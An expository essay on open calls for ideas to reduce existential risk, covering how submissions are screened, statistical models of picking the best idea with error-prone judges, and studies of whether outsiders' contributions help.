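# Open calls for ideas to reduce existential risk, and how the submissions are screened

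## What an open call is and how submissions are screened

An open call is a public invitation to submit ideas, plans or works that requires no credentials. Companies run open calls to find products, and health agencies run them to find campaigns. A few funders and institutes have run them to find ways of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid strike and an artificial intelligence outside human control. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also qualify, even if it killed very few people.

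"Potential" is the awkward word in that definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 and 2013 papers established the term "existential risk", tied potential to technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. This is a practical problem for anyone running a call, because judges can disagree about whether a plan to permanently give up some technology reduces existential risk or creates it.

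A non-specialist is a contributor whose work or training lies outside the call's field. An engineer or a professor may be one. For example, a professor of virology is a specialist in a call on pandemics but a non-specialist in a call on nuclear war.

### What a call may ask for

Organisers ask for quite different things, and what they ask for decides what a judge can check.

- Short project ideas, a paragraph or a page each. Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, offered $5,000 for any idea that his fund liked enough to add to its public list.
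- Full plans, which say who would do the work, in what order and at what cost.
- Arguments that might change a funder's mind. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, announced a contest of this sort because it wanted to keep testing its own views about AI.
- Projects to fund. The applicant wants money and intends to do the work, so the judges have to assess a person as well as an idea.
- Creative works, such as stories, films or images. These are usually meant to move an audience, and a judge has no claim to verify.

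A short idea takes little effort to write and is quick to read, but whoever pays for it still has to find someone to carry it out.

### One submission from start to finish

Screening covers all the steps that reduce a pool of submissions to the few that somebody pursues. *How to (or how not to) implement crowdsourcing*, by Kpokiri, Phiri and colleagues, divides running a health call into seven steps, from choosing the type of call to sharing the ideas back or putting them into practice. Most of what follows here is about one of those steps, evaluation.

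An open call might ask for plans to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight for years. An engineer at a paper mill might send in four pages and an appendix, proposing that governments pay mills to stay ready to turn wood into sugar.

An administrator first checks that the entry arrived on time, is in an accepted language and format, and addresses the subject of the call. The main risk at this stage is an eligibility rule that excludes people the organiser hoped to reach. For example, a rule requiring a university affiliation would exclude an engineer without one before anyone had read the entry.

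The next step is triage, a fast first pass that removes ineligible or plainly unusable entries. A reader with two minutes per entry and three hundred still to read judges by surface signs. That reader may reject the engineer's proposal because making sugar from wood sounds like a crank's idea and the engineer does not use the field's vocabulary. Triage can also pass a fluent entry with no substance, but that mistake is fairly minor because later judges can catch it. Nobody catches a wrongful rejection unless the organiser sends a few randomly chosen rejects to the full panel.

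Suppose the engineer's entry passes the earlier screening. A brewer and a chemistry student have also proposed making food from wood, so somebody has to decide which entries are duplicates, meaning submissions with the same central proposal, whatever their wording. With thirty entries, a person can do this from memory. With thousands, the organiser may convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and group entries whose embeddings are close together because their meanings are similar. This can group different proposals together. The student wants to build new factories and the engineer wants to keep old mills on standby, so a judge who reads only one entry from their group never sees the other plan. It can also separate duplicates, in which case the judges may read one proposal three times and it takes up three places on the shortlist.

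Next, an LLM judge (a large language model that scores, compares or sorts submissions) or several people score each entry for qualities such as importance, feasibility and novelty. Reliability is how far different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same entry the same score. Validity is how far the scores track real quality. If the judges all distrust industrial schemes, their scores for those schemes will be reliable but not valid. Novelty, or difference from what is already known, depends on who is doing the knowing, since an idea can be new to the judge, new to the pool of submissions or new to the field. If researchers have already published on sugar from paper mills, a judge who doesn't know their work may still score the engineer's idea as highly original.

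Ranking submissions by average score can hide disagreement between judges. Marks of 9 and 3 have the same average as two 6s, though in the first case one judge thought the plan was excellent. If ten submissions can win, the difference in score between tenth and eleventh place may also be smaller than the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one. Pairwise comparison, in which judges say which of two submissions is better, avoids the problem of differing strictness. But 100 entries make 4,950 pairs, so judges normally see only a sample.

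The hazard check is for information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, such as a description of a new way to cause harm. In her appendix, the engineer names the few factories on which her whole scheme depends and explains how easily a saboteur could close them. A reviewer might miss this hazard, or might reject a good plan because of one hazardous page. By this stage a dozen people may have read the appendix, and anyone may have if the call ran on a public forum, so a first check for hazards probably belongs in triage.

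The organiser then makes the final choice and need not follow the ranking. The money may run out, or a highly ranked plan may have nobody to run it. The typical error at this stage is to pick ideas that are familiar and easy to defend to a board.

The last step is replying to the author. If the organizers send nothing or only a form letter, they lose their best chance of discovering that a judge misread the plan. They can also undo the hazard check, since an author who is never told why her appendix caused concern may well post it online.

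### Two reasons for opening the search

All this takes far more effort than asking twenty specialists. People who favour a wider search give two reasons for it, and the reasons imply different requirements.

One reason to hold an open call is that outsiders know things that specialists do not. The World Health Organization's *Crowdsourcing in health and health research* (2018) starts from the premise that a diverse group can, in some settings, solve problems that individuals alone cannot. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) similarly treat reducing catastrophic risk as a problem of processing information scattered among many people. But they say that groups tend to do worse when their members' views are highly correlated, and that how members interact matters more than how skilled each one is.

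An open call only partly fits those conditions. Entrants mostly write alone, which protects their independence, but they never talk to one another, so the judges have to do any combining of knowledge. Research on what makes a good team therefore applies only loosely to open calls.

The democratic reason for an open call is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how it is met, and everybody is exposed to extinction. This reason would hold even if no outsider ever had a useful idea, but an open call serves it poorly. Anyone may submit, but the organiser writes the question, picks the judges and controls the money, and the entrants are only those who heard about the call and had time to enter. Someone who took this reason seriously would also want to open the judging.

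### Cremer and Kemp's case, and the replies

Cremer and Kemp give both reasons. They describe a small field that draws on a narrow range of people. Its main centres cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. By their count in December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of those risks were existential.

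Cremer and Kemp think the field's ideas are as narrow as its membership. They use the term "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of transhumanism (the view that posthuman ways of living are worth exploring), total utilitarianism (the view that right action maximises the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that a choice's effects on the far future can outweigh its effects on people alive now). Few people hold even one of these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

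They then give three reasons for wider participation. First, avoiding extinction is a communal project, so anyone who excludes a view needs a compelling argument for doing so. Second, they say democratic procedures reach better answers. They cite a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of individually better ones, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who extended it to democracies. Third, citizens act as a check, since a varied public would hardly agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. They recommend surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied field, with policy proposals going before deliberative assemblies. None of these is an open call, which could at most help make the field more varied.

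Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that supplies much of the field's money and staff. Her post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), reported that some colleagues had told her the community was already cognitively diverse and had then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed criticism, and the philosopher Will MacAskill offered to pay for more of it. These responses are to their credit, but a promise to tolerate dissent does not bring in funders with different views.

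The sharpest reply on the substance came from a commenter who signed as Rubi. The paper took on too much, Rubi wrote, asserted where it should have argued, and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The authors' side answered that breadth was the purpose, and that readers should treat the paper as something like a research agenda. Rubi complained that this left the specific criticisms unanswered, and on future generations the complaint seems fair: if most of the people at stake are unborn, a vote among the living leaves them out. (So does a committee of specialists, of course.)

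*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes both the theorem and Landemore's use of it. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons grant that some diverse groups outperform experts, but only when their members meet a threshold of competence, and they doubt that voters do. Most existential risks are remote, improbable and technically complex, while voters have little incentive to study them and politicians have strong incentives to focus on the next election. Porter and Gibbons claim only that nobody can be confident democracy does best, and they do not claim to know which political system would do better.

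This objection applies much more strongly to voting than to open calls, because a vote depends on the competence of many people, while a call can succeed with one good entry if the judges recognise it, even if most entries are bad. The forum post *Technocracy vs populism* describes the dispute as a spectrum between the two. An open call sits somewhere in the middle because the public proposes ideas and a panel chooses among them, so the panel needs the competence that a vote would require of the public.

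### Where existential risk differs from a product contest

Success in reducing existential risk is rarely observable. A company that runs a contest for a better product can build the winner and see whether it sells, and engineers who asked the public how to stop the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 could watch the well. But as Porter and Gibbons note, nobody can wait until after an existential catastrophe to learn which arrangements dealt with it best. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk over the next century at roughly one in six. If a programme cut that risk in half, the chance of getting through the century would rise from about 83% to about 92%, and humanity has only one such century to observe. If a single proposal had a small effect, nobody could detect it this way.

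So organisers rely on substitute measures, mainly yield, which is the share of submissions that are selected or used. Yield shows how often judges liked a submission or somebody acted on one, but not whether any risk fell.

Some ideas are also dangerous to publish, and people in the field disagree about how many. In the comments on Cremer's post, one person said that people should argue against bad ideas and never suppress them. Another asked whether that included methods for finding weak points in nuclear command systems. A third objected that such methods are instructions, while the dispute was about arguments. The distinction helps, but a full plan often contains both arguments and instructions. Cremer wanted the movement to stop treating everything as an information hazard, a label that can also shield weak work from criticism.

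Finally, the judges often share one outlook. If Cremer and Kemp describe the field correctly, judges drawn from it will tend to share blind spots, and their agreement on an entry will look like evidence that it is good. The Future Fund recognized a related problem when it offered prizes for arguments against its own views on AI. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake, so the fund promised verdicts from a separate jury of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term predictions. Outside judges make a panel's outlook less uniform, but they also tend to know less about the subject, which is a real drawback when the entries are technical.

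### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe whether an open call reduces existential risk, so the case for or against open calls must rest on several kinds of indirect evidence. Theory can show under what assumptions the best idea in a larger or more varied pool should be better, but not whether those assumptions hold. Studies of outsiders can show whether distance from a field helps people solve its problems, but they come mostly from fields where solutions can be tested. It is uncertain whether findings about testable chemistry problems apply to untestable plans for surviving a nuclear winter.

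Reports from calls on existential risk, including contests for artists, are directly relevant, but they are few, the organisers usually wrote them, and winning means only that the judges approved. Unlike those reports, records of very large public calls show how many submissions arrive when anybody may write in, and what share is used. A low share may mean that the ideas were poor or that the screening overlooked good ones. Tests of screening methods can help to distinguish between these explanations. They can measure whether judges agree with one another and whether a language model agrees with them, but they can measure whether the judgements are correct only for submissions whose real quality was eventually found out.

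## The theory of drawing from a larger pool of ideas

A company that asks the public for product ideas usually wants one excellent entry and can discard the rest. A foundation that asks for ways to survive a nuclear winter is in a similar position, though it may fund a handful. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, contrast this with a sales contest, in which the employer earns something from everybody's work. They note that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones. So the average quality of a pool matters much less than the quality of its best idea, and the best idea in a larger pool should be better. A simple model shows how much better it should be, and what happens when the judges fail to recognise it.

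### The best of many draws

In the model, the quality of each idea is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Quality is measured in standard deviations from the average, so about two thirds of ideas fall between −1 and 1, and about one in 740 is above 3. The organiser draws n ideas and keeps the best.

With 50 ideas, the best has an expected quality of about 2.25. With 1,000 it is about 3.24, so twenty times as many ideas add roughly one standard deviation. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only another 0.61. The gains shrink because a new idea raises the maximum only if it is better than every idea already in the pool. The 51st idea has a 1 in 51 chance of being the new best, and the 1,001st has a 1 in 1,001 chance. When a late idea is the new best, it is usually only slightly better than the previous one.

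### Judges who make mistakes

Real organisers see only scores, whereas the theory so far assumes they can tell which idea is best. Let r, a measure of validity, be the correlation between scores and real quality, so that r = 1 means the scores track quality perfectly and r = 0 means they are pure noise. If scores and quality both follow a normal distribution, an idea that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected quality 2r standard deviations above average. The top-scored idea in a pool therefore has an expected quality of r times the expected maximum.

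| Ideas in the pool | Perfect judging (r = 1) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.54 |

An organiser who collects 50 ideas and judges them carefully, at r = 0.7, gets a winner worth 1.57. One who collects 1,000 but can only skim them, at r = 0.4, gets a winner worth 1.30 and would need about 14,000 ideas to match the first. Better judging would be a much easier remedy, since raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 on the same 1,000 ideas increases the winner's worth to 1.62, more than a tenfold larger pool would.

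The second organiser is also likely to be disappointed, because the winning idea scored 3.24 standard deviations above average but its expected quality is well under half that. This gap grows with the size of the pool.

Nobody can calculate r for a call on existential risk, so 0.7 and 0.4 only illustrate careful and hurried judging. (How far judges agree with one another is measurable, and it puts a ceiling on r.)

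An organiser can also combine the two kinds of judging. Suppose hurried readers at r = 0.4 cut 1,000 ideas to 50, and then judges who would manage r = 0.7 on the whole pool choose among those 50. If the two groups make independent mistakes, the winner has an expected quality of about 2.2, well above what either organiser got alone. This is a strong argument for triage, unless the two groups share the same prejudices.

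### Outsiders with a lower average and a wider spread

People who defend open calls usually claim that outsiders' ideas vary more than specialists' ideas, and rarely that they are better on average. Suppose the quality of specialists' ideas has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, while the quality of outsiders' ideas has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they fit a common view of open calls, that they bring in many bad ideas and a few that no specialist would have had.

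With perfect screening, the best of 1,000 outsiders' ideas has an expected quality of −1 + 1.5 × 3.24, or 3.86, compared with 2.25 for the best of 50 specialists' ideas. The outsiders' best idea would have a higher expected quality even if there were 1,000 specialists.

If r is 0.4 for both groups, the outsiders' top-scored idea is worth −1 + 0.4 × 1.5 × 3.24, or 0.94, and the specialists' is worth 0.90. The outsiders' advantage is then only 0.04, and it requires 950 extra readings. Their lower average reduces the value of their top-scored idea by the same amount however inaccurate the judges are, while their wider spread raises it only in proportion to r. When r is below about 0.38, the specialists' top-scored idea is worth more.

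Ideas that differ a lot are easier to rank, so if judges make errors of the same size on both groups, r will be higher for the outsiders, whose ideas vary more. If r is 0.4 for the specialists, it would be about 0.55 for the outsiders, which would raise the value of the outsiders' winner to 1.66. An equal r therefore implies that judges make larger errors about outsiders. Neither equal errors nor an equal r seems more plausible to me by default; the answer depends on how badly unfamiliar vocabulary and methods mislead the panel.

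### When good ideas are rare

Some organisers don't need a ranking and just want to separate the good ideas from the bad so they can read the good ones properly. Suppose a call brings in 1,000 submissions, of which 10 are good, and the screen passes 80% of the good ones and only 5% of the rest. The shortlist then contains 8 good submissions and about 50 bad ones, so only about one in seven is good.

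Even a small error rate lets many bad submissions through when there are 990 of them. If the same screen handled 50 submissions from specialists, 5 of them good, it would pass 4 good ones and about 2 bad ones. An organiser who opens a call to everybody and keeps the old screen should therefore expect a much worse shortlist, even if the call attracts more good ideas.

A second round with the same error rates, and mistakes independent of the first round's, would cut the 58 to about 9, of which 6 would be good. But the two rounds together would lose nearly 4 of the original 10 good ideas.

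### Why people may try less hard in a crowd

The model also treats the quality of each idea as fixed, but quality depends partly on how hard people choose to work. Somebody who faces 999 rivals has little chance of a prize and may send in an hour's work instead of a month's. Terwiesch and Xu describe earlier economic models in which, for this reason, the organiser does best by restricting entry, in one case to two contestants.

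Their own model adds up the entrant's expertise, the return on effort, and luck, and they study cases in which one of these dominates. Adapting a known industrial process to a new site depends on expertise, while finding a pill that reduces grey hair depends on trial and error. They call designing the next generation of ring binder an ideation project, meaning that entrants are equally capable and none of them knows what the organiser will like. A call for short ideas on existential risk seems closest to an ideation project.

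In an ideation project with n entrants, each entrant's effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n², so going from 50 entrants to 1,000 cuts it to about a twentieth. With the logarithmic returns that Terwiesch and Xu use, the drop in effort lowers the quality of the best entry by about a × ln 20, or 3a, where a is how strongly effort improves an entry. The extra entries raise it by b × ln 20, or 3b, where b is the spread of luck. The larger crowd therefore improves the best entry if b is larger than a. In a large contest, entrants can break even on their effort only if b is larger than a, so a contest that attracts a crowd also benefits from it.

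They conclude that an organiser who cares only about the best entry should open ideation and trial-and-error contests to everyone, charge no entry fee and give the whole prize to the winner, but that an organiser who cares about the average entry should not. For contests that depend on expertise, they find that open entry benefits the organiser if expertise varies enough.

Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found mistakes in that last part. An extra entrant lowers everyone's chance of winning but also raises the likely quality of the runner-up, so the strongest entrants may have to work harder to stay ahead. Entrants of middling ability still work less. Since the winner is usually one of the strongest entrants, open entry is worthwhile in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu thought.

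These results apply to existential risk only with a large reservation. In an ideation project, "luck" means the match between an entry and the organiser's taste. A stationery company that picks the binder it likes best has made no mistake by its own standards, but the plan a panel likes best may do nothing about extinction. Terwiesch and Xu leave judging errors out of the model, so their case for a large pool doesn't include the discount that r imposes.

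One of their suggestions that does fit is to hold two rounds. Many people put in a little effort in the first, and a few of them go on to the second, where they have a real chance of winning and therefore a reason to work. An organiser could ask everybody for a page, then ask twenty of them for a plan. Another suggestion, a prize that grows with the performance of the winning solution, would not work for most plans to prevent extinction because nobody can measure their performance.

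### Fat tails and shared ideas

The normal curve is a convenient assumption, and the estimated benefit of a large pool depends heavily on it. Terwiesch and Xu use a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail thins out more slowly. With the standard deviation set to 1, the expected best of n Gumbel draws is 0.78 × ln n, which gives 3.05 for 50 ideas and 5.39 for 1,000. The larger pool therefore adds 2.34, compared with 0.99 under the normal curve. The expected gain is larger still if a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as the typical one.

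Quality could also have a ceiling. If it were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 50 ideas would already average 98, and another 950 ideas would raise that by less than two points. Nobody knows which distribution fits ideas about existential risk. The distribution of the judges' errors matters too. If judges occasionally greatly overrate a terrible idea, a large pool gives them more chances to do so, and a terrible idea will often get the top score.

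The other simplifying assumption is that ideas are independent. People read the same newspapers and watch the same films, so their ideas resemble one another even when nobody copies. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of 0.5 in quality, the expected best of 1,000 falls from 3.24 to 2.29, barely above the 2.25 expected from 50 independent ideas. Repeats shrink the pool further, since 1,000 submissions with 200 distinct proposals count as at most 200 draws. But the ideas of specialists who trained in the same departments may be more correlated than the public's. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 50 specialists' ideas falls from 2.25 to 1.59.

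### Whether diversity beats ability

Variety among contributors ought to help by reducing the correlation among their ideas. The best-known theoretical argument for variety is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Cremer and Kemp rely on it, and Yang and Sandberg cite it as evidence that varied non-experts can outperform experts who are similar to one another.

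Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Their problem solvers are search rules, each made of three different numbers. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four places ahead and eleven places ahead. It repeats the three checks until none of them finds a higher value. In a team, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

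A team of the ten individually best solvers did worse than a team of ten chosen at random. When the numbers in the rules could run up to 12, the random team averaged 94.53 and the best team 92.56. When the numbers could run up to 20, the random team averaged 96.08 and the best team 93.52. The best solvers had similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. With twenty solvers in each team, the gap narrowed to about one point.

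The solvers hardly differed in ability, though. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Selecting solvers for ability could therefore help very little, and the result gives no reason to expect the same from a pool where some people understand the problem and others don't.

They also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best point, that at every other point at least one solver can move on, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. They concluded that, for suitable group sizes, a random group of solvers beats a group of the best ones. Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* gives a counterexample with four points and three solvers. Two of the points have equal value, so solvers can move from one to the other without improving, and the whole group gets stuck.

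The theorem still holds if no two points have the same value, but Thompson, a mathematician, argues that it then has almost no content. She illustrates the proof with a die, each throw of which picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will very probably pick every solver at least once, and all six together always find the best point. Ten thousand throws will very probably pick the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver, and the copies add nothing. The group with all six solvers therefore beats the group with only one, but nobody recruits people this way.

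Thompson also reran the computer experiment and got the same result. But the teams she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity had caused the random teams' success, more of it should have helped.

Later work has also mostly been critical of the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* presents a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions its author considers more realistic. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and were milder, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

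The dispute matters less for open calls than its fame suggests, because entrants do not work as a team. The case for varied entrants can rest instead on the simpler point that the best idea in a pool is better, on average, when the ideas are less correlated.

### Ideas that do harm

The best-of-n model scores every idea on one scale. This is reasonable for the cases Terwiesch and Xu have in mind, such as the purity of a chemical. Plans to reduce existential risk differ in importance, feasibility and side effects, and judges who weigh these differently will not agree on which plan is best. The organiser can keep the best entry under each set of weights, but a single expected maximum no longer means much.

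The model also assumes that the organiser can discard bad ideas with no consequence beyond the time spent reading them. That fails if somebody else can act on those ideas. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action is therefore taken if even one person mistakenly estimates its value as positive. With N people who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

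Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and people independently estimate that value with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each person acts if their estimate is positive. One person would then wrongly act 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person acts rises to 58% with five people and 97% with twenty, even if nobody is selfish or biased. A historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and had not.

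An open call can create this situation if it leads hundreds of people to think about, say, weak points in the food supply, and any of them can publish their ideas. The same situation can arise after the call if several funders receive the same risky proposal and any one of them can pay for it. A larger pool improves the best idea, but it also raises the chance that someone misjudges a bad idea and acts on it.

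Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information and reasoning, though sharing hazardous information may itself cause harm. They can set a higher threshold for acting alone. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Or they can leave the decision to an institution or a majority vote. An organiser could apply the last remedy by taking submissions privately and letting a panel vote before anyone publishes.

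However, the panel should not give each member a veto, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five reviewers can block an idea whose true value is +1, and they make errors of the same size, at least one will block it 58% of the time. A hazard check that requires unanimous approval would therefore reject many good ideas.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does badly when judged against history, because dissidents who acted alone brought about much of what people now regard as progress. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. The historical record is also a questionable guide to existential risk because it comes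 entirely from a world in which nobody's mistake has yet killed everyone.

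## Studies of what outsiders contribute

The argument for a varied pool assumed that outsiders sometimes have ideas no specialist would have. Sociologists of science believed this long before online contests existed. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) cites Joseph Ben-David, who wrote in 1960 that most inventions come from people outside the occupation they change, because its customs don't bind them. But a study that starts from successful inventions leaves out the outsiders who failed. Contests also record unsuccessful entrants, so they allow a fairer test.

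### Whether distant solvers win more often

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a website on which firms post scientific problems that their own laboratories have usually failed to solve. The firm states what a solution must do, offers a prize (about $30,000 on average) and judges the entries without knowing who sent them. Anyone may register. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms. On average, about 240 people read the details of a problem and 10 sent in a solution. The firms declared 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved and gave prizes to 75 submissions, roughly one in 22.

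Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 people who had submitted something and got 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked and for who had chosen to enter, the researchers found that each point further from a person's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4%. They used gender as a measure of social distance, since the scientific establishment has tended to keep women at its edges.

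Both results are less certain than they sound. It isn't clear whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. The raw correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, which could easily be chance with 320 people. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped the people who had worked in teams, the distance result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11), partly because the sample was smaller.

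In the survey sample, 7 of 32 women won, compared with 32 of 288 men. Among all 993 submitters, 9 of 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%) won, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Women were less likely than men to enter after reading a problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that women may have entered only when they were very confident, in which case fresh perspectives would explain little of the result.

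Most entrants were also working in or near their own field, judging by their average distance from the problem of 2.9, and about 65% had doctorates. Winners reported working about 112 hours on average, compared with about 33 for everyone else. There is weak evidence that people with fewer scientific interests did better.

The successful outsider was therefore often a specialist in something else who put in a lot of work. One firm could not interpret a pathology found in its research, even after consulting toxicologists and other specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. Beyond some point, though, distance from a problem probably makes people less likely to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that more distance is always better, because people who felt very far from a problem may never have entered.

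The InnoCentive results may also apply less well to existential risk because of how problems were selected for the website. Firms had no reason to post problems their own chemists could solve, so InnoCentive mostly held problems on which the obvious methods had failed, and people with different methods have an advantage on those. Existential risk research is a young field with few researchers, so it may still have many problems that a competent specialist would solve with a year of funding, and outsiders would have a smaller advantage on them.

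Some later work on the same question is less favourable. In a master's thesis on broadcast search (posting a problem for anyone to solve), Sluijter found that very radical solutions were not necessarily better. The thesis's results did not hold for two of the challenges in its data. Years later, at least two of the firms had not used the solutions. A master's thesis is thin evidence, but this one suggests that the effect of distance varies by problem.

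### Novelty and usefulness

InnoCentive's entrants choose their problems, so it is hard to separate the effect of distance from the effects of talent and motivation. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided this problem by making every participant both an insider and an outsider. They telephoned carpenters, roofers and inline skaters, many of whom leave off their safety gear (masks, belts and kneepads, respectively) because it is uncomfortable. Each person had up to five minutes per problem to suggest improvements to all three kinds of gear. With 71 people from each group, this produced 639 ideas. Eight experts rated the ideas for their own market on novelty and usefulness, without knowing who had suggested them.

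The same person had more novel ideas for other people's gear than for their own. After controlling for other factors, outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel than insiders' and 0.22 standard deviations less useful. The novelty gap is small. If ratings follow a normal curve, a random outsider's idea would be rated more novel than a random insider's about 55% of the time. An organiser who weighted novelty and usefulness equally would gain nothing on average by choosing outsiders' ideas over insiders'.

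However, an open call depends on its best ideas. Between the 85th and 95th percentiles, outsiders' novelty advantage was 0.34 to 0.41, while their usefulness disadvantage was below 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Franke and colleagues emphasise the novelty result, but the usefulness result seems at least as encouraging. It suggests that the outsiders' most useful ideas were about as useful as anybody's, although a five-point scale may not capture differences among the top ideas. The analysis treats novelty and usefulness separately, so it doesn't measure how often a single idea was both highly novel and highly useful.

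The trade-off between novelty and usefulness was greater when the fields were less alike. Ideas that crossed between skating, a hobby, and either carpentry or roofing were more novel but less useful than ideas that crossed between carpentry and roofing, which are similar trades. Franke and colleagues concede that the skaters were younger and more creative than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

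Participants used only about two of their five minutes. Each extra minute was associated with an increase of 0.24 in novelty and 0.21 in usefulness. The increase in novelty was slightly larger than the one associated with being an outsider, and outsiders' ideas were less useful. This doesn't prove that making people think longer would help, since people with good ideas may simply have more to say. But it is consistent with the hours that InnoCentive's winners put in, and an organiser can influence effort more easily than distance.

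Franke and colleagues also speculate that outsiders might add over $40 million in sales to a product project at the manufacturer 3M. They took the difference in forecast sales between two kinds of 3M project and divided it in proportion to the novelty effects in their study. They rightly caution against taking the figure literally, since it relies on expert ratings of kneepads to estimate sales.

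Ideas from an open call also have to compete with those of professionals. Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, compared users' entries in a real contest for baby products with ideas from the firm's own professionals. The firm's executives rated all the ideas without knowing their source. Users' ideas scored higher on novelty and customer benefit, and ranked among the very best on both measures more often than chance would predict. Feasibility was not a serious problem. Poetz and Schreier claim only that users' ideas can complement professionals' ideas under certain conditions, which is about as much as one contest at one firm can support.

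The executives' approval also does not show that the ideas would have sold. RSM Discovery (2017), a publication of the Rotterdam School of Management, describes a study that looked at sales and profit. At the Japanese retailer Muji, the best-selling and most profitable furniture often came from ideas submitted by the public. Muji chose which ideas to manufacture, so this shows that some submissions were good and that someone identified them, but not that the typical submission was good.

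The users in the baby-products contest were not professional designers, but they knew a great deal about the products from using them. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. The nearest equivalents are probably people who have lived through famines or epidemics, and people who run the systems that would have to keep working in a catastrophe, such as power grids and paper mills. The baby-products result is a better argument for inviting these groups than for inviting the public in general.

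### When extra entrants help

Studies of who wins leave open how many people to invite. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines this question with data from TopCoder, a website where elite programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder ran several contests at once on the same problem, so the researchers could compare contests with different numbers of rivals. The data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems and include every contestant's score.

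When a contest had more competitors, scores fell across the whole range, but the best score fell less than the rest. This fits Terwiesch and Xu's model, in which adding competitors reduces each one's effort but gives the contest more chances at a very good solution. The two effects were of similar size, so which was larger depended on the problem.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of areas of knowledge that a solution drew on. Problems within one area usually had a standard approach, and adding contestants made the winning solution worse because they discouraged one another, and the lost effort outweighed the extra chances of a good solution. On problems that spanned several areas, extra contestants discouraged one another less and did more to raise the best score, so adding people improved the result on the most uncertain problems.

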